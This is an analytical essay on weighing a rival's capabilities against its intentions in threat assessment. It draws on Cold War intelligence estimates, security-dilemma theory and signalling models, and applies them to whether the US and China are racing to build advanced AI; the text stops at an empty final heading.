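# Capabilities versus intentions in threat assessment and the US–China AI race

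## Judging a rival by what it can do, and the security dilemma

Threat assessment, a part of intelligence and defence planning, means judging how much harm another state could do and how likely it is to do it. Analysts have argued for about a century over how much weight to give a rival's forces versus its plans. Military staffs settled on the cautious approach of preparing for what the enemy can do. Scholars of international relations have since warned that two states that each assume the worst about the other's weapons can become enemies without either wanting it. The same disagreement now appears in American policy on Chinese artificial intelligence. People dispute whether the two countries are racing to build the most advanced systems, and whether export controls should depend on what a chip can do or on what its buyer intends.

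A capability is what a state could do with the forces, technology and resources it has or could soon build. An intention is what the state plans to do, or would do in given circumstances. A motive is the reason behind an intention. A state with a defensive motive may still intend to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of France in 1799, whose government wanted only to keep what the Revolution had won and concluded that it could do so only by attacking. France's neighbours had to deal with the attack even though its motive was defensive. Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at Notre Dame, makes the same distinction in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 policy brief from International Security. He writes that a state that wants security may seek it peacefully or by eliminating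 its rivals.

### The commander's estimate

The capabilities rule is the advice to base threat estimates on what an adversary can do rather than on what it seems to intend. It comes from a staff procedure called the commander's estimate, in which the intelligence officer lists the courses of action open to the enemy and the commander tests each of his own options against every item on the list. Harold Kehm, in *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, an essay for the CIA from the 1950s, dates the American version to the years after World War I. Under the older doctrine, officers had guessed the enemy's mission and reasoned from there to his next move. Reformers thought this required clairvoyance and pushed officers to guess the worst the enemy could do and base everything on that guess. To support the argument, an instructor at the army's staff college liked to cite a German commander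 of World War I who changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different orders.

The young CIA had no doctrine of its own, so it borrowed this one. In *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, Abbot Smith explained to the agency's analysts what "capability" meant. He defined it as a course of action that a foreign state was able to take and that would affect American security if it did. Analysts had to work out these capabilities from facts such as troop numbers, factory output and morale. One example was that China could commit and supply about 150,000 troops in Indochina.

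Smith also distinguished gross capabilities, which ignore opposition, from net capabilities, which account for it. "The USSR can launch a general war" is a statement of gross capability, and it is true even if the war would be suicidal. Smith thought policymakers needed estimates of net capabilities but often did not get them, because intelligence agencies had no access to American war plans. Kehm disliked these terms. He thought that what a state can do always depends on circumstances. For example, the Soviet ability to stir up a war in Thailand depended heavily on whether Thailand's neighbours backed it.

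Neither man excluded intentions. Any large state can do far more things than an estimate can list, and Smith's example of a capability not worth listing was a British conquest of Iceland, which Britain could certainly have managed. He let analysts drop a course of action if it served none of the state's objectives, conflicted with the political or moral limits on its rulers, or would require too great a sacrifice from them. Each of these tests requires a judgement about intention. He wanted analysts to apply them carefully, since few people had foreseen Tito's break with Stalin, and he kept Soviet war with the United States in every estimate, however improbable it looked.

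Kehm went further, pointing out that military doctrine had always required intelligence officers to say which enemy courses of action were more probable wherever they had evidence, a requirement people kept forgetting. He had met a successful officer who taught his juniors to prepare against the enemy's most dangerous capability. This is the worst-case assumption, which treats an adversary as if it will use its capabilities in the most harmful way open to it. Kehm objected that anyone who plans this way has assumed the enemy will choose its most harmful option, which is a guess about intentions. The doctrine instead called for a choice that balances losses and gains across everything the enemy might do.

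### Why analysts prefer forces to plans

Forces are easier to observe than plans. Divisions and missile sites are physically visible, while a plan to use them may be known to a handful of people who, as Rosato notes, want to keep it secret even in an open democracy and can lie if pressed. Kehm, who wanted a paragraph on enemy intentions in every estimate, agreed that nobody could measure intentions as precisely as capabilities. But even counts of weapons can be wrong, as in the American "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, and it is harder still to judge how forces would fare against an opponent's. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) reports the historian Ernest May's finding that before 1914 governments read one another's intentions better than their capabilities. Before World War II, few people expected the German blitzkrieg to defeat France, and many greatly overrated strategic bombing.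 Jervis thinks only war reveals the true military balance.

Intentions can also change faster than a state can build defences. Leaders cannot bind their successors or even themselves, and Jervis's 1978 article notes that a peaceful neighbour may stop being peaceful because minds change, new leaders take power, values shift or new opportunities arise. This is probably the strongest argument for judging rivals by capability, but it applies to some rivals more than others. A state that lacks the means to attack has to build them first, which Jervis observes almost always takes time and is hard to hide, so a sudden change of mind is most dangerous in a rival that already has the forces.

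Leaders can also lie about their intentions. Vladimir Putin assured Barack Obama that Russia would not seize Crimea and, days before invading Ukraine, told the German chancellor Olaf Scholz that he would pull troops back. Bick and Potter (2026) give both examples in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*. They accept that analysts with limited time have had good reason to favour what they can observe, but they want leaders' words to count for more now. Putin had described his aims in Ukraine for years, most fully in a long essay in the summer of 2021, yet American analysts concluded that he was preparing a large assault only after they had specific intelligence on Russian plans. On their account, leaders lie mostly about timing and means, and often state their long-run aims openly. This is plausible, but in the main cases, Ukraine and Syria, a leader did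 act on what he had said. A fair test would also have to count the threats that leaders did not carry out.

### Singer's formula

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer put the two ingredients into one expression. Helen Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, identifies his article as the apparent source of a formula that defence analysts still use:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

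Because the threat is the product of capability and intent, it disappears if either falls to zero. Singer, writing about disarmament, wanted to reduce capability by handing weapons to the United Nations. As Greenhough remarks, the Soviet threat instead ended when the intent disappeared.

An example with illustrative numbers shows where the formula and the capabilities rule part company.

| | Capability | Intent | Perceived threat |
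|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Rival B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Rival A, after its intent rises | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

B is the greater threat by the formula, but A is the greater threat by the capabilities rule. If A's intent rises to 0.6 before the observer can rearm, the threat from A becomes 0.54, which is six times what it was and three times the threat from B. An observer who had prepared mainly for B would then be in danger.

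If the observer has underestimated each rival's intent by 0.1, the threat from A is 0.09 higher than it seemed, and the threat from B only 0.03 higher. Mistakes about intent matter more when the rival is more capable, which is a decent reason to watch A closely even while B looks more hostile. But the formula does not support leaving intent out altogether. Ranking rivals by capability alone gives them all the same intent score, and setting that score at 1 is the worst-case assumption Kehm complained about.

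### The security dilemma

Observers often infer a state's intent from its arms, so the estimates of capability and intent in Singer's expression are often not separate. The political scientist John Herz called the resulting problem the security dilemma in 1950, and the British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same problem a year later. As Jervis later put it, many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe.

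Suppose two states are both content with the status quo. The first cannot be certain of the second, so it adds to its forces. It sees no need to explain itself, because, as Jervis writes in *Deterrence and Perception*, leaders generally believe that their own peaceful intentions are clear and rarely try to see their actions as an adversary would. The second state sees more weapons and raises its estimate of the first state's capability, say from 0.5 to 0.6. It can find no innocent reason for the weapons, so it also raises its estimate of intent from 0.2 to 0.3. The perceived threat, the product of the two, rises from 0.10 to 0.18, whereas the change in capability alone would have raised it only to 0.12. The second state therefore arms as well. The first knows that it threatened nobody, so it concludes that only an aggressor would have reacted this way, and the cycle repeats.

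Statesmen have assumed that their own military measures don't threaten peaceful countries. Jervis quotes US Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told senators in 1949 that any nation which thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Before World War I, the British held that a superior German fleet would expose their island to conquest, while their own fleet, however large, could never bring them nearer to Berlin. They overlooked that the Royal Navy could seize Germany's trade and colonies in any quarrel.

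A government can take this lesson too far, as Britain did in the 1930s when, anxious not to repeat 1914, it treated Hitler as the insecure leader of a country with limited grievances. An observer who sees a rival arming still has to decide whether the rival is frightened or aggressive, and the theory of the security dilemma does not settle that for any particular case.

Jervis identified two conditions that affect how severe the security dilemma is. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. The second is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell arms and policies that only protect a state from those that also let it attack. Combining the two conditions gives four situations.

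| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive arms** | Most dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and striking first pays. | The dilemma remains but is milder. Arming adds more to one's own security than it takes from the rival's. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. A build-up of offensive arms gives warning. | Safest. Peaceful states buy defences, and aggressors show themselves by what they buy. |

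Beliefs about technology matter here as much as the technology itself. European leaders before 1914 thought they were in the top left box. The war soon showed that trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thinks Europe would have been in the safest box if its leaders had understood their weapons.

Distinguishability determines whether capabilities can serve as evidence about intentions. Jervis's example is the nuclear missile of the 1970s. A land-based missile could retaliate against cities or strike the enemy's missiles first, so a large stock of them revealed little about its owner's plans. Missiles on submarines were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and could not hunt other submarines. A state that relied on them, and gave up the means of finding enemy submarines, would have shown that it was not preparing to strike first. But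 navies also need anti-submarine weapons to protect shipping, so keeping them was not clear evidence of a plan to strike first. With a dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, observers have to tell one use from the other, and whether they can do so for AI chips in China is disputed.

### Can a state know what its rival intends?

John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago, the best-known offensive realist, holds that great powers can never be certain of one another's intentions and so must compete for power. Rosato has made the most detailed case for this pessimism. He argues that intentions are private, that states planning aggression hide it, and that peaceful states may bluff to deter attack. Even a state that reads a rival's current intentions correctly learns little about those of the rival's next government.

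Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd answer that behaviour can reveal what words cannot. A costly signal is an action that a state with hostile plans would find too expensive or constraining to fake. Cutting one's forces, passing up an easy conquest or buying mainly defensive weapons all hurt an expansionist more than a state with no wish to expand. (A brief on AI from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term more broadly and includes statements, provided the sender will pay a price for backing down.)

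Rosato replies that great powers seldom restrain themselves in this way, because cutting arms leaves them exposed. He also does not think weapons can be sorted into offensive and defensive types, because delegates to the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not separate the two, and great powers have so many missions that they need both anyway. Other sceptics add a "Goldilocks problem", in which a gesture large enough to prove peaceful intentions is too dangerous for a nervous peaceful state to make, while a hostile state could easily copy one small enough to be safe. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, disputed Rosato's conclusions in the same journal.

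Kydd had already built a model that bears on the Goldilocks problem. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) presents it with simple payoffs. A benign state gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits a cooperating partner, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if its partner exploits it. A hostile state has the same payoffs, except that it gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 2 for exploiting a cooperating partner. Trust, *t*, is the probability that the other side is benign. Suppose a benign state expects other benign states to cooperate. In a single encounter, its average payoff is 2*t* − (1 − *t*) if it cooperates and *t* if it refuses, so it cooperates only if *t* is above one half.

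Kydd puts a smaller encounter before the main one. With these payoffs, and trust (*t*) below one half, a benign state will risk cooperating in the opening round if the stakes are at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times those in the main round. A hostile state prefers to grab what it can immediately if the opening stakes are at least 2*t* times the main ones. When trust is 0.2, benign states cooperate and hostile ones do not if the opening stakes are between 0.40 and 0.67 times the main ones, so each side learns which type it faces. Such a range exists at every level of trust above zero. This is Kydd's answer to the Goldilocks problem, and its logic is hard to fault.

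The same arithmetic also partly supports the pessimists. At a trust of 0.05 the band runs only from 0.10 to 0.11, and no government knows its rival's payoffs well enough to target so narrow a range. Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory with human subjects. Signals worked best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicts, but the effect was much smaller than the model implies. Benign pairs often failed to cooperate even under the best conditions, and low initial trust substantially reduced cooperation. Heads of government may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but these results don't fully support either camp.

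Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why peaceful intent is harder to prove than willingness to fight, though he does not think reassurance is impossible. A rising state has reason to behave well while it is still weak, so its good behaviour now is weaker evidence of what it will do once it is strong. The available gestures usually require even an honest state to give up some security. And the observer often cannot tell which issue a concession concerns, or whether the same restraint would extend to the issues the observer cares about most.

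Much of this dispute is about how much confidence a state needs before it cooperates. Rosato shows convincingly that certainty is out of reach, while Glaser and Kydd require only enough evidence to make cooperation the better bet. The amount required depends on how much a state would lose by misplacing its trust. If a benign state loses *L* instead of 1 when exploited, it should cooperate in a single encounter when *t* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 0.5 for a loss of 1, 0.9 for a loss of 9 and 0.99 for a loss of 99. A state that could lose everything in one blow therefore needs something close to the certainty that Mearsheimer says it cannot have. A state that can recover from a betrayal needs less, as Jervis argued in 1978 when he wrote that states which can survive a surprise attack have time to wait and see.

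Stephen Walt of Harvard asks instead what states respond to in practice. In the account he developed in the 1980s, how threatening a state looks depends on its total power, its nearness, its offensive forces and how aggressive its intentions appear. Apparent intent can outweigh the other three. Jervis gives the example of Britain and France, which each felt safer when the other rearmed after Hitler came to power. That makes little sense if only capability counts. An offensive realist can accept the example and still say that a shared enemy explains it, and that such trust is shallower than it looks. Rosato argues in a later book that even pairs of great powers with a reputation for mutual trust, such as Britain and the United States during their rapprochement, mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage. Walt would reply that mistrust comes in degrees, and that states choose their allies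 and enemies by how much they mistrust them.

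## How the rule fared in Cold War estimates

From 1950 the American intelligence agencies recorded their joint judgements in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which the CIA drafted and other agencies could dissent from in footnotes. Many are now public, so historians can compare the forecasts with what the Soviet Union later built. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat, made this comparison for the whole Cold War in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a study for the CIA. He writes that analysts often hedged towards the most plausible worst case because they believed an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to unnecessary precautions.

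Nobody has an overall accuracy score for the NIEs. Abbot Smith, who had explained "capability" to the CIA's analysts, describes in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969) how he tried to calculate one and gave up. He would have had to go through at least 25,000 judgements, most of them too easy to deserve credit and many impossible to check. The three cases below are well known because people thought the estimates had gone wrong, so they are good evidence of how estimates fail but not of how often they do.

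### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon able to reach the United States from Soviet territory. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Earlier NIEs had forecast that the first ICBMs would be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The agencies then brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959, a reaction Garthoff calls somewhat panicked. In December 1957 they forecast 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but the actual number in 1961 was four.

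The American press credited the Soviets with hundreds of ICBMs, and John Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election, as a National Security Agency official recalled in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981). By then the agencies disagreed about the number. For mid-1961 the CIA projected 150 missiles, the army and navy 50 and the air force 200, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The same evidence could support very different numbers. When the Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long stretch in 1958–59, the air force thought the missile was finished and crews were already deploying it, while the other services and the CIA correctly suspected technical trouble.

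Abbot Smith thought the forecasts rested mainly on American missile experts' opinion of how many ICBMs a country could manufacture in a given time after a successful test. That is an estimate of capability, the kind the capabilities rule requires. To turn it into a forecast, the agencies had to assume that Moscow would build about as many as it could. The CIA's June 1961 estimate acknowledged that indirect evidence and interpretation of Soviet military thinking played a much larger part in its missile figures than in its bomber figures, for which the agency had good production data.

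The hidden guess becomes visible when the forecast is written as the number a state could build multiplied by the share of that number it chooses to build. If the Soviets could have built 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, forecasting 500 meant assuming a share of 1, which is the same step as setting intent at 1 in Singer's formula. The true share was 4/500, or less than one per cent. A defender of the rule could object that the 500 was wrong too, because the first Soviet ICBM was too bulky for anyone to deploy in large numbers. The objection has some merit, but the missile's faults only explain why Soviet leaders preferred to wait for a better one, and the estimators still had to guess at that choice.

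Satellite photographs led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in September 1961, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now inferred that Moscow had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few first-generation missiles and proceed with a smaller successor. The air force dissented, putting the number at about 50.

The September estimators also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, using a much better method. For the high figure, they assumed 12 missile complexes under construction or about to be, with eight launchers each, plus 25 launchers that might already exist, for a total of 121. For the low figure, they assumed eight complexes and 10 existing launchers, for a total of 74. In the October 1963 NIE, the agencies put the operational force at 105 to 120. Once analysts could see the building sites, they could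 forecast two years ahead largely by counting, because the Soviets had already made most of the relevant choices.

Forecasts that went beyond what analysts could see continued to miss, and not always on the high side. The figures here are Garthoff's.

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | 700–800 heavy bombers | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 |
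| February 1960 | 250 medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers by mid-1961, then no growth | 709 at the peak |
| June 1961 (air force only) | Up to 1,150 ICBMs by mid-1965 | 209 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 ICBMs by mid-1970 | 1,371 |

The third row helps explain the second. The Soviets were building many missiles, but most were shorter-range ones aimed at targets in Europe and Asia. American estimators cared most about attacks on the United States and called the other theatres "peripheral", though Moscow did not see them that way. Garthoff calls this mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival sees the world as you do. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes the inflated forecasts of the 1950s to the same habit.

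The error in the last row is in the opposite direction. By the mid-1960s the estimators had assumed that the Soviets wanted only a satisfactory deterrent, for which a few hundred ICBMs would be enough. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also wanted a deterrent and had decided on more than 1,000. Guessing openly at Soviet intentions did not make the forecasts accurate, but it did let others see the assumption and challenge it.

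### Cuba, September 1962

In December 1960 the air force warned that the Soviets might exploit their missile advantage within two years. A crisis did come within that time, but Garthoff traces it to Soviet weakness. Khrushchev had few ICBMs but plenty of medium-range missiles, and in 1962 he sent some of the medium-range missiles to Cuba, within range of American cities.

On 19 September, as large shipments of Soviet arms arrived in Cuba, the agencies issued a special estimate, SNIE 85-3-62, *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They judged that Moscow's main purpose was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They wrote that the Soviets could gain considerable military advantage from putting medium-range missiles on the island, but thought this would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would require a far greater willingness to take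 risks than Moscow had shown. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites.

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimating office, defended its September 1962 estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He argued that the estimators had no direct evidence and drew a reasonable inference from Soviet conduct. The CIA's inspector general later found that, of a thousand or more reports from observers in Cuba, only eight might have pointed to strategic missiles. Kent thought two or three of them should have made the estimators reconsider, but none had arrived by 19 September, when the estimate was issued. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly shown ground reports to be wrong. So the estimators considered how cautious Soviet leaders had been in earlier crises and how strongly Americans felt about Castro,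 and concluded that Moscow would not take the risk. They missed the decision, Kent wrote, because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He took some comfort from the outcome, since the Americans reacted as his office had expected and Khrushchev backed down.

Michael Douglas Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, an article for the CIA's journal, objects that nobody had tested the assumption that Soviet leaders understood the American mood. He thinks the estimators expected those leaders to reason like Western rational actors. Khrushchev feared an invasion of Cuba and believed that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. Smith's criticism is persuasive because the estimators had already concluded that Moscow wanted to deter an invasion but, as Kent admits, did not consider that Moscow might see long-range missiles as a stronger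 deterrent.

The estimators had listed the missiles among the things Moscow could do, but discounted them based on their judgment of Soviet intentions, as Abbot Smith's guidance allowed. An analyst who followed the capabilities rule and discounted nothing would have warned of the missiles and the light bombers, which did arrive, but also of a Soviet submarine base, which never appeared. Kent thought this kind of estimate was tempting but useless, because policymakers would either tire of false alarms or take fright and make a drastically wrong decision.

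Four later crises in Garthoff's study give a rough idea of how often assuming the worst would have been right. American agencies watched Soviet forces gather for possible interventions in Czechoslovakia in 1968, Afghanistan in 1979, and Poland in 1980 and again in 1981, and each time they could not tell whether Moscow would use them. An analyst who always assumed the worst would have predicted four invasions and been right about two. Four cases are too few to support a rate, but this is a much better record than the missile gap would suggest. Troops massed on a border are stronger evidence of a coming attack than factories that could build missiles.

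The harm from a false alarm also depends on how a government responds to it. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had expected missiles in Cuba since at least August. Donald Steury's introduction to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994) credits the discovery to McCone, who pressed for U-2 flights against his analysts' advice. If missing the missiles would do 50 times as much harm as making a flight, and a flight would find any that were there, the flight is worth making when the chance of missiles is above two per cent. Kent's office could have kept its view of Soviet intentions and still asked for more photographs.

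Abbot Smith later suggested wording for what he thought his colleagues had been trying to say: they considered the missile deployment unlikely, but the matter was so grave that the government should prepare for it anyway. He doubted that this wording would have saved their reputation. Although the estimate contained many doubts, Robert Kennedy remembered it as advice "without reservation" that the missiles would not come.

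When the response is military, false alarms and even correct ones can do great harm. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, argues that the United States could have tolerated the missiles in Cuba, since it later lived with a Soviet arsenal more than ten times as large as in 1962. His argument relies heavily on hindsight, because nobody in 1962 knew that deterrence would hold for decades. But he is right to weigh the danger of removing a threat against the danger of leaving it in place.

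### Team B

The low forecasts of the 1960s left many officials suspicious of the NIEs as Soviet forces grew in the 1970s. Members of a presidential advisory board on intelligence thought the estimates too complacent and proposed letting outside sceptics see the same secret data and write a rival version. William Colby, then head of the CIA, turned them down, but his successor George Bush agreed in 1976. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the main panel, which became known as Team B.

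Team B faulted the NIEs for counting weapons and neglecting what Soviet leaders wanted them for. It concluded that the Soviets were preparing for a third world war as if it were unavoidable, and that they might well expect to have enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly. Ten years later, Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and proposing radical disarmament.

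Garthoff concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the NIE proved wrong, but he is a harsh critic of Team B, so his verdict calls for some caution. Team B's hardware forecasts are easier to judge. It expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, and they had 235. It forecast a mobile defence against ballistic missiles, which they never fielded. It worried that they would build the SS-16 mobile ICBM in numbers and turn the shorter-range SS-20 into an ICBM, and they did neither. Team B also denied that the needs of the civilian economy were restraining the Soviet military. In 1982 CIA analysts found that Soviet defence spending had grown by only about two per cent a year since 1976, half the earlier estimate or less, and that spending on weapons had barely grown.

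The official estimates of Soviet hardware were already too high, and Team B's were higher still. According to Garthoff, every annual NIE on Soviet strategic forces from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast Moscow would modernise them. From 1978 to 1985, even the low end of the estimated range for warheads exceeded the true number.

Team B's reasoning about intentions was also flawed. The panel found no evidence that the Soviets could detect submarines other than by sound, and regarded this as ominous. An analyst convinced of a rival's hostile aims can take missing evidence as a sign of concealment, and then hardly anything could change his mind. Team B also argued that the Soviet build-up exceeded any requirement for mutual deterrence. By that test the United States looked more aggressive, since in 1980 it had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

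Officials in the State Department's intelligence bureau also wrote about Soviet intentions in 1976, in a dissent to that year's NIE, and reached nearly the opposite view from Team B. They thought Moscow was modernising its forces to avoid falling behind, and doubted that Soviet leaders expected any gain over the next ten years large enough to change their behaviour much. Their forecast was better, though a defender of Team B could reply that Soviet leaders may have wanted superiority and failed to get it, and Garthoff concedes that we cannot fully determine what they believed. Still, considering intentions raised the assessed threat in one estimate and lowered it in the other, even though both used much the same evidence.

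### Criticisms of worst-case reasoning

In 1978, Garthoff published a list of ten fallacies in estimating Soviet intentions. *Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005) discusses two that bear on these cases. One is the belief that preparing for the worst case also covers lesser threats. Measures designed for the worst case may not work against a lesser threat, or may do serious harm. The other is judging a rival's forces to be larger than deterrence requires and inferring aggressive intent from the surplus, as Team B did.

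In his later study for the CIA, Garthoff adds that American analysts treated the Soviet threat as fixed. They almost never considered that Soviet forces were partly a response to American ones. A worst-case estimate could therefore help bring about the threat it described by leading to more American weapons, which is an example of the security dilemma. The Soviets appear to have reasoned the same way. Their intelligence estimates always assumed that the other side would start the war, and in 1981 Soviet intelligence began an alert for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and NATO that lasted through much of the decade.

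Frank Stech's *Political and Military Intervention Estimation* (1979), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, describes the fallacy of "when in doubt, assume the worst". An analyst who takes a rival's hostility for granted never examines the reasons for believing in it. He also assumes that the rival will build up its forces as far as it can. Together these assumptions lead him to predict all-out production, which is a fair description of the missile gap. Stech also notes that intelligence agencies warn often because they dread missing a warning. The leaders they serve, who dread false alarms, learn to treat the warnings as hedging.

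In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts lists worst-case analysis among the popular cures for intelligence failure that create new problems as they solve old ones. For example, in May 1973 Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, thought an Arab attack more likely than his intelligence officers did, but none came. When he worried again that October, he could no longer persuade his colleagues, and Egypt and Syria attacked. Betts also repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and each year denied the predictions of war that people brought him. The researcher boasted of having been wrong only twice, but his forecasts would have been no help in 1914 or 1939, when war came.

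### What agencies and leaders look at

These critics describe how analysts should reason. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines what evidence governments actually use to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials. Her cases were British views of Nazi Germany before World War II and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She did not test whether the observers were right, since that would require knowing what German and Soviet leaders intended. All the observers served Western democracies, so officials in a one-party state may judge intentions differently.

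Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how observers infer an adversary's intentions. Under the capabilities thesis, they look at the adversary's arms, and above all at large changes such as a unilateral cut. Under the behaviour thesis, they look at other actions that require a sacrifice, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining a binding international organisation. Under her own selective attention thesis, what they notice depends on their beliefs and on the organisation they work for.

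Her thesis fitted the cases best. In both the Carter and Reagan administrations, intelligence agencies leaned on inventories of Soviet weapons, which they had spent decades studying. Leaders relied more on what they already believed and on their impressions from personal meetings. On her account, a hawk can dismiss even a major sacrifice as a trick or a sign of economic trouble, while a conversation in which the other side gives up nothing may win over another leader. A costly signal can therefore reassure a rival only if it reaches someone prepared to believe it.

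Yarhi-Milo returned to the Carter years in a book that includes the chapter *US Decision Makers' Perceptions of Soviet Intentions*. Carter began his term optimistic about the Soviet Union and ended it committed to competing with the Soviets, so their political aims were a pressing question throughout. Yet she found that those aims played no significant role in assessments of the Soviet threat in the NIEs of 1977–80. Most of those estimates covered current and projected Soviet strategic forces and how Moscow might use them in war. Team B's complaint that the agencies neglected Soviet intentions therefore had some basis, even though its own account of those intentions was badly wrong.

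## Whether China and the United States are racing: what each side infers

People who say that China and the United States are in an AI race may mean any of three contests. The first is a commercial contest for customers and technical standards. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, described winning it as a world that runs on the American "technology stack". The second is military. *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, published in The Cipher Brief, describes the winner as the country whose armed forces adopt AI fastest. The third is to be first to build AGI, meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

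Only the contest for superintelligence could end with a permanent winner. Those who worry about it think AI might begin to improve itself so quickly that the first country to reach that point would gain a lead no rival could ever close. In the other contests, a company can win back lost customers and an army can copy a rival's drones. So evidence that China is competing hard for AI customers, or buying AI for its army, is little help in judging whether it is trying to reach superintelligence first.

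In late 2026 the strongest models are American, and the best Chinese ones trail by some months. The gap in chips is wider. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A race is conceivable because China's models are close behind, but its chips would make it hard for China to win.

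### The American case for assuming a race

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the recommendation as a sign of how firmly Americans believe that a race has begun. The recommendation concerns what the United States should do, so it is not evidence that China is racing.

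Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, told the House intelligence committee in March that US intelligence agencies consider China the most capable competitor in AI and believe it aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. The agencies had given the same aim and date in 2025. China's State Council had set 2030 as the target for becoming a world leader in AI in a plan published in 2017. A country could lead the world in AI by selling the most of it, and Gabbard's statement did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

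Others believe that China is revisionist, meaning that it wants to overturn the present international order, and argue that a state with such ambitions would not pass up the most powerful tool available. Gabbard told the committee that China wants forces able to seize Taiwan. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI, and thought the survival of the free world was at stake.

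The argument also requires that Chinese leaders believe superintelligence is both near and decisive. Aschenbrenner's prediction implies that in 2024 they did not yet believe this. The agencies also see China's aims as milder than the word "revisionist" suggests. They think that Beijing would probably prefer to gain Taiwan without a war, and that it wants more power partly to fend off threats.

A defender of the capabilities rule can assess the threat from China without considering what Beijing believes. The chips that firms use to answer customers' questions can also train new models, and the engineers who build shopping assistants could work on superintelligence. A one-party state could order its firms to hand over both. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so other governments might notice the change late. Jervis's reassurance that a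 rival usually needs time to build the means of attack would not apply, because China would already have them.

China could quickly narrow the gap in AI development by redirecting compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI. Suppose, hypothetically, that American data centres hold 100 units of compute and devote 30 to developing the most advanced models, while Chinese data centres hold 20 and devote 2. The American effort is then 15 times as large. If Beijing took control of half of China's compute and devoted it all to this work, the ratio would fall to 3 to 1, even with no new chips.

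This is a good reason to watch China's total compute as well as its current research programmes. China could probably start a race quickly, but it might not be able to win. Beijing can redirect only the chips it already has, and if American companies also committed half of their compute, the ratio would go back up to 5 to 1. Chips of different makes scattered over many sites are also hard to combine for one large training run.

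### Evidence that China has other priorities

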